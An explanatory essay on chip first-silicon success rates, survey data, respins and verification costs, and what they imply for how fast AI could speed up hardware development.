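# What chip first-pass success rates imply for AI-accelerated hardware development

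## What is first-pass success, and why does it bear on how fast AI could improve?

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a circuit that a factory builds up in layers on a piece of silicon. The largest now hold tens to hundreds of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that make up logic and memory. A factory run is slow and expensive, so engineers design a chip in software and test the design at length before the factory builds it. First-pass success means the chip goes into production from its first physical build. Industry surveys call this first-silicon success. Only 5% of the chip engineers who answered Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reported it.

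The rate matters for AI because AI runs on chips. Better chips give developers more computing power, which allows better AI, which might then design even better chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, calls this the chip technology feedback loop and puts its lag at many months, because factories have to adopt the new technology and make the chips. The loop's speed depends in part on how many times designers must build a chip before it is fit to sell, and on whether a very capable AI could manage with one build.

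### From specification to production

A chip project begins with a specification, which sets out what the chip must do, how it connects to other parts, and its targets for speed, power use and area. Architects work out an arrangement of processing units and memories that could meet it. Engineers then write the design in register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which describes what the chip's logic does on each clock cycle. For example, a line of RTL might define a counter that goes up by one each cycle unless a reset signal is on.

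Verification means checking, before the chip is built, that the design does what it should. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) describes it as running through the whole project, since a failure at any stage can send engineers back to an earlier one. Engineers write a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to the design and compares the outputs with the behaviour they expect. Simulation, which runs the design as software on ordinary computers, remains the main method. Emulation runs the design on reconfigurable hardware, which is much faster than simulation but much slower than the finished chip. Formal verification proves mathematically that the design has a stated property for every possible input.

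Teams combine these methods because each leaves gaps. Simulation covers only the situations that an engineer or a random generator tries, and there are far too many possible situations to run them all. A proof covers every input, but only for the properties that someone thought to state, and proof tools scale poorly to large designs. Emulation is fast enough for heavy workloads and rules out some shortcuts that simulation allows. *CHIPKIT* (2020), which describes an open-source framework for making test chips, gives the example of a testbench that fills a memory in zero time, which no real chip can do. Teams also measure coverage, the share of the design's behaviour that their tests have exercised, but as Zheng and colleagues point out, no single measure can establish that verification is complete, so someone has to decide when to stop. According to *Chat Debugging* (2026), a study of engineers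 working with AI to debug circuits, long simulation times and the pressure to reach the market keep teams from checking indefinitely.

Layout turns the RTL code into the physical shapes that make up the chip. Synthesis software first translates the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections, using a library of standard cells from the factory. *AutoEDA* (2025), a paper on automating these tools, describes the next steps. Floorplanning arranges the large blocks, placement gives every gate an exact position, clock-tree synthesis builds the network that keeps the clock signal in step across the chip, and routing draws the metal wires. Engineers then check that signals arrive on time, that the shapes meet the factory's rules, that the layout matches the netlist and that the power supply is adequate.

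All of this depends on the process design kit (PDK), the factory's package of rules and device models. The factory built and tested transistors to get the measurements behind those models. This matters for the argument about AI because even a chip that works first time relies on physical trials that someone else has already done.

Tape-out is the release of a chip's finished layout to the factory. The factory adjusts the layout for manufacture and makes the masks, patterned plates that carry the images for the chip's layers. Fabrication then takes months. Machines pattern the layers one after another on a silicon wafer, starting with the transistors and then adding the metal wiring that connects them. After the wafer is tested, a saw cuts it into chips, and each good chip goes into a package that protects it and connects it to a circuit board. One pass through mask making, fabrication, packaging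 and testing is called a build, or a "spin".

When the first chips come back, engineers spend weeks or months running, testing and debugging them, a stage called bring-up. The chip now runs real software at full speed, so it reaches situations that the simulations had no time to cover. It is also much harder to study. An engineer can stop a simulation and read any signal in the design, but a physical chip exposes few of its signals, and a failure may not recur when engineers try to reproduce it. *Logic Bug Detection and Localization Using Symbolic Quick Error Detection* (2017) attributes most of the cost of this stage to tracing a crash or wrong output back to the bug that caused it. If the chip proves good enough, the firm puts it into production. Otherwise, the engineers revise the design and order another build, called a respin.

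### Escapes, respins and steppings

An escape is an error that verification missed and engineers find only in the physical chip. Not every escape forces a respin, because engineers can sometimes work around the fault in software. Firms have to respin when software cannot adequately resolve the problem, as Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* notes of chips for cars. So a chip can count as a first-pass success and still go on sale with known bugs.

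Respins differ a good deal in size, so a count of builds doesn't show how much of the chip changed each time. A full respin changes the transistors as well as the wiring and needs a full or nearly full set of new masks. A metal-only respin leaves the transistors where they are and changes the connections between them in a few upper layers. Designers make this possible by scattering spare cells, gates that do nothing, across the layout in advance. If fixing a bug takes one more gate, new wiring can connect a spare one to the circuit. The engineering blog VLSI Universe, in *Metal ECO*, puts the number of new masks at two to four, against around 100 for a full set, though these figures are indicative and vary with the manufacturing process. In *Metal ECO implementation using Mask Programmable cells*, Wadhwa and Gupta (2015), two engineers at the chipmaker NXP, recommend the method for bugs that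 turn up in silicon because it avoids changing every mask. Some changes still require altering the transistors, and Siemens, whose software supports both kinds of respin, lists resizing cells and adding buffers among them.

A chip's revision label, called its stepping, often records the kind of change made. Under a common convention, the first build is A0, a change to only the metal layers gives A1, and a change to the transistors gives B0. A processor sold as B0 has therefore probably been through at least two builds. But a new stepping doesn't always mean the earlier one was unfit to sell, because firms also revise chips already on sale to make them faster or to get more working chips from each wafer.

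### The dispute over physical trial

Let D be the time that design, verification and repair take, B the time of one build together with its bring-up, and n the number of builds. The time to production is then roughly D + nB. An AI that thinks faster than people shrinks D. B depends mostly on machines and materials, and on how long engineers need to test the chips. The disagreement about trial and error is about n, which must be at least one, though a sufficiently capable designer might need only one build.

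Some writers on AI, including several prominent ones who expect a much smarter AI to destroy humanity, hold that such an AI could get hardware right with little or no physical trial. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares software with space probes. Programmers experiment constantly and fix whatever breaks, because each trial takes almost no time or money. Builders of a probe spend a long time getting it exactly right and pack as many experiments as they can into its one flight. On this view, the amount of trial and error in a field mainly reflects how slow and expensive trials are, and an AI that found every physical test painfully slow would look for ways to need fewer of them. The probe example is weaker than it looks, because engineers skip the trial flight but still test the parts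 at length on the ground.

Critics answer that designers have to test their work in the physical world repeatedly, and that thinking cannot change the pace of those tests. The forum essay *Contra EY* says that stories of rapid AI takeover assume, without stating it, that no trial and error will be needed. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, grants that intelligence helps with prediction but holds that at some point somebody has to run an experiment to check the prediction. The same newsletter's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* argues that more computer simulation does not remove this need, because a simulator is only as good as the real-world data used to correct it.

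Arguments this general are hard to settle. In *the missing half of ai futurism debates*, Epoch AI proposes making them more definite by choosing a specific technology, fixing some assumptions about the AI, and estimating how long that AI would take to develop it. Chips suit this approach unusually well. Few fields simulate so thoroughly before building. Designers work with parts that the factory has already measured, and they have strong reasons to avoid a wasted build. The industry has also counted its builds for two decades, so both sides have a record to argue from.

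*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, another forum essay, concedes that an experienced engineer can design a circuit board with a good chance that it works first time. It attributes this to the chips on the board, which behave very predictably when used as specified. That is true of finished chips, and the record of first builds might show whether designing new ones is as predictable.

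### Two arguments from one record

The pessimist about speed can argue as follows.

1. Chip engineers simulate and check their designs before building more thoroughly than engineers in almost any other field.
2. Most chip projects need more than one build all the same.
3. They need it because the first chip reveals facts that no further thought about the design would have revealed.
4. Most other hardware is harder to simulate than a chip.
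5. So an AI that develops new hardware will need repeated builds, in most fields more of them than chips need, and the pace of building will limit the pace of progress.

The claim about what engineers learn from the first chip is easy to leave out, but the conclusion does not follow without it. A field might respin its products often because its engineers are hurried or because respins cost less than delay.

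The optimist starts from the same projects.

1. A large chip contains billions of transistors that have to work together.
2. Human teams typically bring such a chip to production after two or three builds, so the design must have been very nearly right before the first.
3. The errors that remain are mostly mistakes, such as a case that someone overlooked or a test that nobody had time to write.
4. A better reasoner makes fewer mistakes, and a faster one has time for more tests.
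5. So a sufficiently capable AI would need few builds after the first, and perhaps none.

A simple model shows how the same record can support both arguments. Suppose that serious errors escape verification at random and independently of one another, with an average of m per chip. The chance that a first build has none is then e^(−m). A first-pass rate of 5% corresponds to an m of about 3, and only three serious errors in a device with billions of transistors seems to support the optimist's case. But raising the rate to 90% would require cutting m about thirtyfold, to 0.1, and designers would have to find those last errors in a design that had already passed every check they knew how to run.

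The model is crude, because errors cluster and firms also respin chips for other reasons, but it helps show where the disagreement lies. In the model, m is the sum of r, the errors that a good enough reasoner could have found before tape-out, and k, the errors caused by facts that nobody could have worked out from the information available at the time. Better reasoning can push r towards zero, but it cannot raise the first-pass rate above e^(−k). Even the best designer imaginable would succeed first time in only 37% of projects if k were 1, compared with 95% if k were 0.05.

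Two commenters on the nanobot essay argued over much the same point without the algebra. One thought that small uncertainties compound in a one-shot attempt until success becomes unlikely. The other replied, in effect, that people depend on tight feedback from the world because their reasoning has a high error rate, and that a mind with a much lower rate could make much more progress between experiments. Both can be right about r. Neither commenter indicates how large k is, and we are unlikely to find out by reasoning about intelligence in general.

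### What both arguments take for granted

Both arguments treat the survey figure as a measure of how often designers get a chip right. Siemens' *Part 12* (2023), which reports an earlier round of the survey, counts builds before production. Semiconductor Engineering's chart of the same series describes the successes as designs that are functionally correct and manufacturable. Counting builds can overstate the rate of correct designs, because a firm may ship a chip with a bug that software can hide. It can also understate the rate when a firm rebuilds a correct chip because a customer changed the requirements.

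Some escapes are errors of reasoning, such as overlooking a case that the specification plainly covers, and a better engineer would have caught them. Others happen because a measurement is missing, as when a transistor model is slightly off. Many failures are harder to classify. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes products that fail once all the parts interact under real conditions, even though every block is correct, coverage is complete, the formal proofs go through and the software boots in emulation. Some of those interactions were "never stated explicitly until bring-up exposes them". It is unclear whether only the physical chip could have exposed them, or whether engineers lacked the time or breadth of knowledge to state them earlier, both of which an AI might have.

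Both arguments assume that firms are trying to succeed the first time, but some plainly expect not to. Semiconductor Engineering reports that large companies making chips for their own use often budget for a respin, and it quotes an executive at the design-software firm Synopsys as saying that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four. A team that plans to build twice may tape out before finishing its checks so that its programmers get a real chip sooner. Its respin is then weak evidence of what careful design could have achieved. This helps the optimist's case, but less than it might seem to. If well-funded firms build early because that is the cheapest way to find the last errors, an AI in their place might do the same.

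How far chip results extend to other hardware depends on whether chips are typical. A pessimist would say that chips are the easy case, because factories have measured the parts and the logic reduces to ones and zeros, so anything less tidy must go worse. An optimist can say that chips are in one respect a hard case, because they pack billions of parts together at the limit of what factories can make, and competition leaves designers little room for safety margins. A designer who only needs something that works can often leave wide margins, as bridge builders do when they make a bridge stronger than the expected load requires, and a design with wide margins can work even when the designer doesn't know many of the details.

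## How often do chips work at the first build?

The 5% figure comes from a survey that Siemens, a large seller of chip-design software, runs about every two years. For most of the 2010s, the figure in the same survey was about 30%. Siemens changed how it recruits respondents between then and the 5% result, so some of the drop may be due to a change in who answered.

### The survey and its question

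Ron Collett's research firm started the series by surveying chip engineers in North America in 2002 and 2004, then stopped. According to Siemens' *Prologue* (2013), the design-software firm Mentor Graphics, now part of Siemens, commissioned a new survey from Far West Research in 2007 and switched to Wilson Research Group in 2010. Wilson Research Group still carries out the survey, while Siemens writes the questions and analyses the answers.

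Harry Foster, Siemens' chief scientist for verification, explains the method of the 2016 round in *Trends in Functional Verification*. His team kept Collett's wording wherever it could. It took names from eight acquired lists covering every region and market, and left out the company's own customer list to avoid biasing the results. Each invitation carried a single-use code so that nobody could answer twice. The team then discarded careless replies, such as those from people who chose "a" for every question. That left 1,738 participants, compared with 201 in Collett's 2004 survey.

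These totals include people who work on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that the buyer configures after manufacture. An FPGA design needs no masks or factory run of its own, so it has no builds to count. First-silicon success applies only to the other participants, whose projects Siemens labels IC/ASIC. (An ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, is a chip made for one kind of job.) This IC/ASIC group made up 55% of the 1,492 participants in 2020 (Foster, 2020, *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study*) and 320 of the 604 in Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study*. Most rounds therefore have far fewer answers about builds than participants.

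The survey asks how many spins a project required between its start and final production. Answers run from one up to "seven or more".

### The answers since 2004

| Survey round | First-silicon success | Where participants came from |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2016 | 30–33% | Industry lists |
| 2018 | 26% | Industry lists |
| 2020 | 32% | Industry lists |
| 2022 | 24% | Industry lists |
| 2024 | 14.4% | Sample provider |
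| 2026 | 5% | Sample provider |

The figures up to 2020 come from Siemens' *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*, the 2022 figure from Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*, and the last two from Siemens' announcement of the 2026 results. For the years before 2010, Siemens charted the number of builds back to Collett's 2004 survey. It concluded from the 2012 round that projects were doing no worse, and perhaps slightly better, although designs had become more complex. That comparison is loose, because Collett's survey was small and covered only the United States and Canada.

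The early figures are accurate to within a few percentage points at best. For the 2016 survey round, Foster's paper gives "about 30 percent", while Siemens' *Conclusion* (2017) gives 33%. Foster also found that people from a single list, who worked on more advanced projects, had dominated the 2010 responses, and he left that round out of most of his later trend charts. Still, the rate was near 30% in round after round, even though sample sizes varied widely.

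### How much of the fall is real?

The drop from 32% in 2020 to 24% in 2022 happened under the old recruitment method, but it is weak evidence of a lasting decline. The rate had fallen to 26% in 2018 and then recovered. The 2020 figure may also be slightly inaccurate, because the share of participants from North America fell by 11 percentage points in that round while the shares from Europe and India rose. Foster warned in the written report on the round, *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study*, that this shift could bias the findings.

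The next drop, from 24% to 14.4%, coincides with the change in recruitment, which Siemens describes in *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*. Until 2022 Siemens recruited from industry lists, including the membership of Verification Academy, its own training site. Since 2024 it has used a firm that supplies survey participants, who must meet criteria meant to confirm relevant experience. The wording of the recurring questions stayed the same, but Siemens advises against treating results from before and after the change as equivalent measurements of the same population.

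The new method seems to have brought in more people responsible for whole systems, which could affect the count. An engineer who verified one block of a chip might not hear about every respin, or might not count one that another team's block had caused. Someone in charge of the whole product would probably count them all. If so, the reported number of builds would go up even if projects were going as before.

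Siemens has also published two conflicting accounts of how it found the 2024 participants. Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report*, which presents the 2024 results, describes a randomized sample from several acquired industry lists, in nearly the same words as the 2020 report. The 2026 methodology paper describes a sample provider. The later account is more likely to be right, since Siemens wrote it to explain the change, and the earlier one may have reused an old description. Still, the error is worrying because it concerns the round in which the rate first fell far below its old range.

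Siemens also reports that unusually many participants skipped certain questions in the 2024 round. If the question about builds was one of them, the 14.4% comes from fewer people than the sample size implies, and those who skipped it may have differed from those who answered. Skipping was much less common in the 2026 round, at between 0% and 5% of participants for most questions and about 10% at worst.

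The last drop, from 14.4% to 5%, is the easiest to interpret because Siemens recruited participants the same way both times. Five percent of 320 is 16 people. If all 320 answered and were a random sample of engineers on such projects, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3% to 8%. Siemens had 597 participants in 2024. Assuming half of them worked on IC/ASIC projects and answered the question, that year's interval is about 11% to 19%. The intervals don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. But both intervals assume a random sample, and a sample provider's pool is not a random draw from the world's chip engineers.

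#### A changing mix of projects

The mix of chips in the survey has also changed. AI accelerators, processors specialised for the arithmetic that AI needs, appeared in 27% of IC/ASIC projects in 2020 and, according to SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*, 32% in 2022. Siemens's 2026 survey had particularly strong participation from people working on CPUs, GPUs and AI accelerators. Siemens considers this consistent with the growth of those markets but acknowledges that outside sources do not validate the exact mix.

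A shift towards accelerators could explain part of the fall in first-build success, but it would have to be extreme to explain all of it. Suppose no accelerator project succeeded at the first build in 2022. The other 68% of projects must then have succeeded about 35% of the time to give an overall rate of 24%. If both rates stayed the same, accelerators would have to make up 59% of projects to bring the overall rate down to 14.4%, and 86% to bring it down to 5%. The shares needed would be even higher in practice, since some accelerator projects presumably did succeed.

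Bigger chips don't necessarily do worse. Siemens' *Conclusion* reports that in the 2014 round, 34% of designs with more than 80 million logic gates succeeded at the first build, compared with 27% of designs with fewer than 5 million. The difference was statistically significant, and Siemens saw the same pattern in 2016. It suggests this was because teams on small designs had fewer verification engineers and used fewer of the advanced methods. On that evidence, a move towards large designs would have raised the overall success rate.

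Semiconductor Engineering's *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg* argues that there are too few leading-edge designs to account for the fall to 14%. That may be true of the industry, but such designs could be much more common in the survey. Brian Bailey, who wrote the article, adds in a comment that the survey doesn't identify what caused its trends, and he mentions cost-cutting during an industry slowdown as another possible cause. Siemens's paper for Verification Academy refers to an "apparent decline" and says that no single data point explains it.

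#### Two other measures from the same survey

If the new participants had more troubled projects, other measures of trouble should also have jumped in 2024. The share of FPGA projects in which no non-trivial bugs reached the finished product was 22% in 2016, 17% in 2020 and 13% in 2024. About two-thirds of IC/ASIC projects were behind schedule in most survey rounds from 2007 to 2020, and 75% were in 2024. Both measures got worse, but by much less than first-silicon success did.

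The change in recruitment may have had little effect, and chip projects may really have started needing many more builds. Or projects may have become only slightly worse, and the count of builds may be more sensitive than the other measures to who is answering. The schedule figure fits the second explanation slightly better, since an unexpected respin usually makes a project late. But a firm that had planned for a respin could need one and still finish on time.

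#### The sponsor and the respondents

Siemens sells tools meant to prevent these failures and uses the fall to market them. Flaherty quotes a Siemens vice president calling the drop "astonishing and shocking" in an article on the company's new verification tools. This commercial interest is a good reason to want independent figures, but a weaker reason to think Siemens exaggerated the fall. The company had the same interest throughout the 2010s, when Foster kept reporting that the number of builds was not getting worse. Siemens itself also published the warning about comparing rounds.

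The survey also samples people but reports its results as shares of projects. Projects with more engineers are therefore more likely to be included, and two colleagues may describe the same chip. In 2020, the average project with more than 80 million gates had about 34 design and verification engineers at its peak, compared with about 10 on a project with fewer than a million. If every engineer were equally likely to take part, the average large project would be more than three times as likely as the average small one to supply any given answer. The survey also does not weight chips by the number sold. Its results describe the experience of engineers, which may be quite different from the record of a typical chip.

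### From success rate to number of builds

The average number of builds matters more for the speed of hardware progress than the share of chips that need only one. In the formula D + nB, each additional build adds B to the schedule. A project that succeeds on its second build and one that succeeds on its fifth both count as failures in the first-silicon rate, but the latter needs three more builds.

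Let p be the share of projects that need one build. The mean number of builds is then

mean n = 1 + (1 − p) + (share needing more than two) + (share needing more than three) + …

The first two terms give a minimum mean of 2 − p builds per project, which was 1.68 in 2020, when p was 32%, and 1.95 in 2026, when p was 5%. If every project that failed on its first build had succeeded on its second in both years, the fall in p would have added only 0.27 of a build to the average project. At an illustrative six months per build, that is about seven weeks. But if every project that failed on its first build in 2020 had needed four builds, the mean would have been 3.04, with the first-silicon success rate still at 32%.

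The two measures can move separately. In the 2018 round, Siemens found that fewer projects succeeded at the first build but more succeeded at the second, so the average may barely have changed. Two years earlier, Foster had noted that first-build success was holding steady while second-build success was declining.

The published summaries give less detail on later builds than on the first. For 2026, Siemens reports that the overwhelming majority of respondents needed multiple builds. For 2024, Semiconductor Engineering quotes a Synopsys executive as saying of the survey that "50% do a second round". If he meant that half of all projects reached production on the second build, then about 36% needed three or more, and the mean was at least 2.2 builds. He may have meant something looser, so these figures are only rough estimates.

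If the average project takes 2.2 builds, an AI whose designs always worked on the first build would save an average of 1.2 builds per project. This figure is rough because metal-only and full respins count equally in the survey.

A second build also doesn't prove that the first chip failed to work. The survey lists excessive power consumption, slow timing paths and poor yield (the share of chips on a wafer that are good) among the flaws that lead to respins. A chip with any of these problems might still compute every answer correctly. A phone maker could not sell a processor that drains the battery, but a laboratory that needed it could run it on wall power. It is also unclear how engineers count a chip they built only to test an idea, since that build comes between the start of a project and final production.

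The survey counts builds before production, which requires meeting a commercial standard. An AI developer that urgently needed computing power might start using a first build that an ordinary firm would revise, accepting slower chips or throwing away more of each wafer. For such a developer, the survey overstates the number of builds needed to get a useful chip, though it provides no way to estimate by how much.

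### How biased would the sample have to be?

The finding that most surveyed chip projects need more than one build is firm, because sampling bias would have to be large and persistent to overturn it. Suppose half of all chip projects succeed at the first build. For the survey to find the 32% reported in 2020, engineers on successful projects would have to be about half as likely to end up in the sample as other engineers (0.32/0.68 = 0.47). For the 5% reported in 2026, they would have to be one-nineteenth as likely. Engineers on troubled projects may well be more willing to answer a survey about verification, but a bias that large would have had to persist through every round since 2010 and under both recruitment methods.

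The size of the fall is much less certain. If the change in recruitment made engineers on successful projects about half as likely to be included, relative to the others, as they had been before, it would produce the whole drop from 24% to 14.4% without any change in the industry. Moving from lists of verification specialists to a sample provider's pool could plausibly do that. The further drop to 5% is probably real among the people the provider reaches, though part of it may come from the changing mix of projects. A forecast of AI-driven chip design can safely assume that most projects today need at least two builds, but it should not assume that the first-pass rate has fallen sixfold since 2020, or extrapolate that trend.

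## Why does checking a chip design cost so much?

Chip engineers spend roughly half of a project checking the design. Checking is expensive because a chip can be in far more situations than anyone could test, and because simulators and emulators run thousands to billions of times slower than the finished chip. A mathematical proof can cover every situation, but writing one has required rare expertise, and engineers have mostly managed it only for parts of a processor.

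### Why testing can only sample

A chip's state is the combination of values in its storage bits at one moment. Each bit is 0 or 1, so a design with n bits has up to 2^n states. Ten bits allow 1,024 states. Three hundred bits, fewer than five 64-bit numbers take up, allow about 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Large processors have many millions of storage bits, and each added bit can double the number of states.

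The number of possible inputs grows in the same way. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a single instruction that combines two 80-bit numbers. The instruction has 2^160 possible pairs of inputs, and a machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need more than 10^31 years to test them all.

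Checking a modern processor is feasible only because the work doesn't grow in proportion to the number of states. Many states can never arise, and most of the others resemble one another. An adder that handles a thousand varied pairs of numbers correctly will probably handle the next pair correctly too. Engineers therefore test a sample of situations. They list those that seem likely to cause trouble and generate random tests weighted towards them, hoping to hit some unlisted situations as well. Bentley's *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor* reports that the team working on that processor, which Intel launched in 2000, tracked almost 2.5 million conditions within the chip's units and more than 250,000 that involved several units. By tape-out, the team's tests had reached almost 90% of the conditions within units but only 75% of those involving several units.

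Even with sampling, the cost of checking tends to grow faster than the chip. A simulator computes new values across the design for every clock cycle, so a design twice as large takes roughly twice as long per cycle. It also takes more cycles to test, because it has more behaviour to exercise. If the number of cycles also doubles, the computing bill quadruples. Engineers also have more bugs to trace and fix. Intel's engineers logged 7,855 bugs in the Pentium 4 before tape-out, about four and a half times as many as in the Pentium Pro at the same stage.

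### How slowly does a simulated chip run?

A simulation of the whole Pentium 4 ran at three to five clock cycles a second on the computers Intel had at the time. The Core i7 came out eight years later, and its simulation ran at two or three cycles a second. Intel's computers had become much faster between the two projects, but the larger design offset the gain. The finished Core i7 ran at 2.66 billion cycles a second, so simulating one second of its operation at 2.5 cycles a second would take about 34 years.

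Engineers make up for the low speed of simulation by running many short tests on many machines. By the end of the Pentium 4 project, Intel had several thousand computers simulating the chip and kept them busy more than 90% of the time. By tape-out they had simulated 238 billion cycles, which a single 1 GHz chip would run in about four minutes. (Bentley's paper gives two minutes, which seems to be a mistake.) Kaivola and colleagues likewise say that all the simulation done before the Core i7 was first built amounted to no more than a few minutes of running time on one chip.

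Emulation is much faster. An emulator typically runs about a million cycles a second, so emulating one second of the Core i7's operation would take about 45 minutes. Engineers can go faster still by loading the design onto a set of configurable chips (FPGAs), but they usually see less of what happens inside the design.

Siemens (2026) announced in April that it and the chip company NVIDIA had used an FPGA system of this kind to capture trillions of cycles in days. Knowles (2026), in *Siemens, NVIDIA hit chip verification milestone for AI*, puts the total at tens of trillions, compared with the millions, or at most a few billion, that simulation and emulation usually manage in a practical time. Take 3 × 10^13 cycles and a chip that runs at 1.5 GHz:

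3 × 10^13 cycles ÷ 1.5 × 10^9 cycles per second = 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours

This is about 80 times the running time Intel managed for the Pentium 4, but still less than a working day for one chip. A data centre with 10,000 of the chips would run that many cycles in two seconds. Even if the tests were a fair random sample of real use, 3 × 10^13 cycles without a failure would show only that each chip probably fails less than once every two hours. Engineers do better by targeting their tests, but this requires knowing where bugs are likely.

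### How much of the cost is people?

In Siemens's 2026 survey, verification took roughly half of project time. SemiWiki, summarising the 2022 round, gives about 70% and says the share had barely changed since 2008. The share probably didn't fall that much in four years while designs grew more complex. The change in how Siemens recruits participants may explain some of the gap, and the two summaries may also be measuring slightly different things.

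Staff counts lead to a similar estimate. SemiWiki reports that the mean peak number of design and verification engineers on a project had grown to about 12, which probably means 12 of each, and that designers spend 49% of their time on verification. If the two groups are equal in size and verification engineers spend all their time checking, about 75% of the engineering labour goes into checking (the average of 100% and 49%). Kaivola and colleagues say that a new processor design at Intel typically took more than 500 engineers two to three years, or at least 1,000 to 1,500 engineer-years. If half of that went into checking, one design would need at least 500 engineer-years of checking.

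Firms cannot always hire that many people quickly. Intel started on the Pentium 4 with ten experienced verification engineers and recruited about 60 more over two years, mostly new graduates. At one stage the original ten spent a quarter of their time recruiting, and they then had to train the new hires.

An AI could take over much of this labour, but thinking faster would not make a simulator run faster, so it matters how much of the work is waiting for machines. In SemiWiki's breakdown of verification engineers' time, creating tests and running simulations take 21%. Nearly all the rest goes into planning tests, building testbenches and debugging. SemiWiki gives planning 47% and debugging 13%, but it may have swapped the two, since Siemens singles out debugging as the effort most worth reducing. Either way, people do most of the work in these tasks.

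Better thinking can also replace some computing. Intel's engineers found 1,554 of the Pentium 4's 7,855 bugs, about a fifth, by reading the code. They found another 3,411 by simulating one section of the chip at a time, which was much faster than simulating the whole chip and made it easier to set up awkward situations. Near the end of the project, they found that one large set of tests had exercised less than 10% of the paths through the processor's microcode, the small programs that carry out its more complicated instructions. The test writers had avoided certain slow operations because the simulator was so slow. When the team added those operations to the tests, it found several more bugs. A careful reader of the test plan might have spotted the gap without any simulation.

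### Does simulation set the pace?

People interested in self-improving AI have argued about this since at least 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky asked in *Sustained Strong Recursion* what would happen to Moore's law if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers. Moore's law is the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every 18 months, and he guessed that each doubling would take perhaps 19 months instead. He thought Intel could spread its simulations over clusters of older machines, and that the extra cost would be a tiny part of its income.

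Jed Harris, who had worked at Intel, disagreed in the comments. He said that more computing power speeds up progress, probably almost in proportion. The slowest signal paths on a chip limit its clock speed, and engineers rely on realistic physical simulation to find those paths and check their fixes. Better simulations let them work with smaller safety margins. Harris guessed that with computers from ten years in the future, the same designers could finish a design cycle hundreds of times faster. He also doubted that Intel could simply buy more machines, because few programmers could write software that ran well on many processors. If Harris was right, even a far more intelligent designer would have to wait for current chips to simulate the next ones.

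Intel's simulations ran at the same speed for the Core i7 as for the Pentium 4, which fits his account. Each generation of computers was just about fast enough to simulate the next, larger chip at the same slow speed.

But another commenter pointed out that individual processors had already stopped getting much faster, so if their speed was the bottleneck, chip progress should have stalled. If many processors could do the job instead, Intel could have spent more on them and pulled ahead of the trend. Progress would have stayed on trend only if parallel software happened to improve at exactly the right rate. It seems more likely that Intel bought as much simulation as it needed to meet its schedule and had little reason to buy more. Harris himself later accepted that Intel could speed up familiar kinds of simulation almost in proportion to the number of processors. He expected trouble mainly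 where a new chip broke the simulation software's basic assumptions.

The case for buying more machines is strong for verification in particular. Most tests are independent of one another, so a thousand machines can run a thousand tests in the time the longest one takes. Adding machines doesn't speed up a single long run, because each cycle depends on the one before. If starting an operating system takes ten billion cycles, it would take more than a hundred years at three cycles a second, however many computers the firm owned. An emulator running at a million cycles a second would need less than three hours. A firm can therefore shorten its long runs by buying the right equipment, but only as far as the fastest available emulator or FPGA system allows.

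The time people take limits how much faster computers can speed up verification, and the time machines take limits how much faster thinking can. If w is the share of verification time spent waiting for machines, infinitely fast computers would make the work 1/(1 − w) times as fast, and infinitely fast thinkers would make it 1/w times as fast. Engineers spend 21% of their time creating tests and running simulations. If all of that were waiting for machines, infinitely fast computers would speed up verification by a factor of only 1.3, while infinitely fast thinkers would speed it up nearly fivefold without any new machines. The real limits could be quite different, because the 21% is a share of engineers' working hours rather than of elapsed time, and engineers can do other work while simulations run. Still, Harris's factor of hundreds looks much too high for verification unless people became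 faster too.

An AI developer with plenty of money could then buy more machines to shorten the remaining wait. Simulation would mainly cost the developer money, though the longest runs would still set a modest minimum delay.

### How a proof covers every case

Formal verification covers every possible input instead of a sample. For this, Intel has relied most on symbolic simulation, which runs the design on letters instead of numbers. Suppose a small circuit should output 1 exactly when its two inputs differ. A tester would try all four combinations of 0 and 1. A symbolic simulator labels the inputs a and b, traces them through the gates, and produces a formula for the output, such as "a or b, but not both". The software then checks that this formula matches the specification for all values of a and b. One symbolic run replaces only four tests in this example, but for the instruction with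 two 80-bit inputs, it could in principle replace all 2^160.

The formulas can become enormous. Software often stores a formula as a binary decision diagram, a graph that branches on one input bit at a time and merges branches that lead to the same result. The diagram for addition stays small if the software takes the bits in a suitable order, but the diagram for multiplication grows exponentially with the length of the numbers in any order. A direct check of a large multiplier therefore soon runs out of memory.

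Storage makes automatic checking even harder, because a circuit's behavior then depends on all its inputs since it started. A model checker, a tool for proving properties of such circuits, can find every state the design can reach and test the property in each. It can describe large sets of states with formulas instead of listing them, but each extra storage bit can still double the number of states, and on a large design the formulas usually become too large for the computer to handle.

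Engineers can avoid listing every state by using an invariant, a statement that is true when the chip starts and that every possible step keeps true. By induction, it then holds however long the chip runs. For example, an engineer might want to prove that a controller never gives two processor cores permission to use a memory at the same time. Knowing only that this holds now may not be enough to show that it will hold after the next step, because a leftover request inside the controller might cause it to grant the second core permission too early. The engineer therefore adds a statement about where requests can be, then perhaps another to support that one, until the statements together are enough to prove that they will all still hold after any step. Kaivola and colleagues' invariant for one section of the Core i7 had about 800 parts, and they describe the skill of finding such statements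 as "still something of a black art".

### What happened when Intel replaced tests with proofs

The Pentium 4 was the first Intel project to use formal verification on a large scale during design. By tape-out the team had more than 10,000 proofs, which had exposed over 100 bugs. Bentley believes about 20 of these would have escaped every other check before the chip was built. One of them affected multiplication for roughly one in 5 × 10^20 random pairs of numbers, so a chip doing a billion random multiplications a second would hit it about once in 16,000 years. But Bentley considered a proof of the entire processor far beyond the tools of the day, and Intel kept its full programme of simulation.

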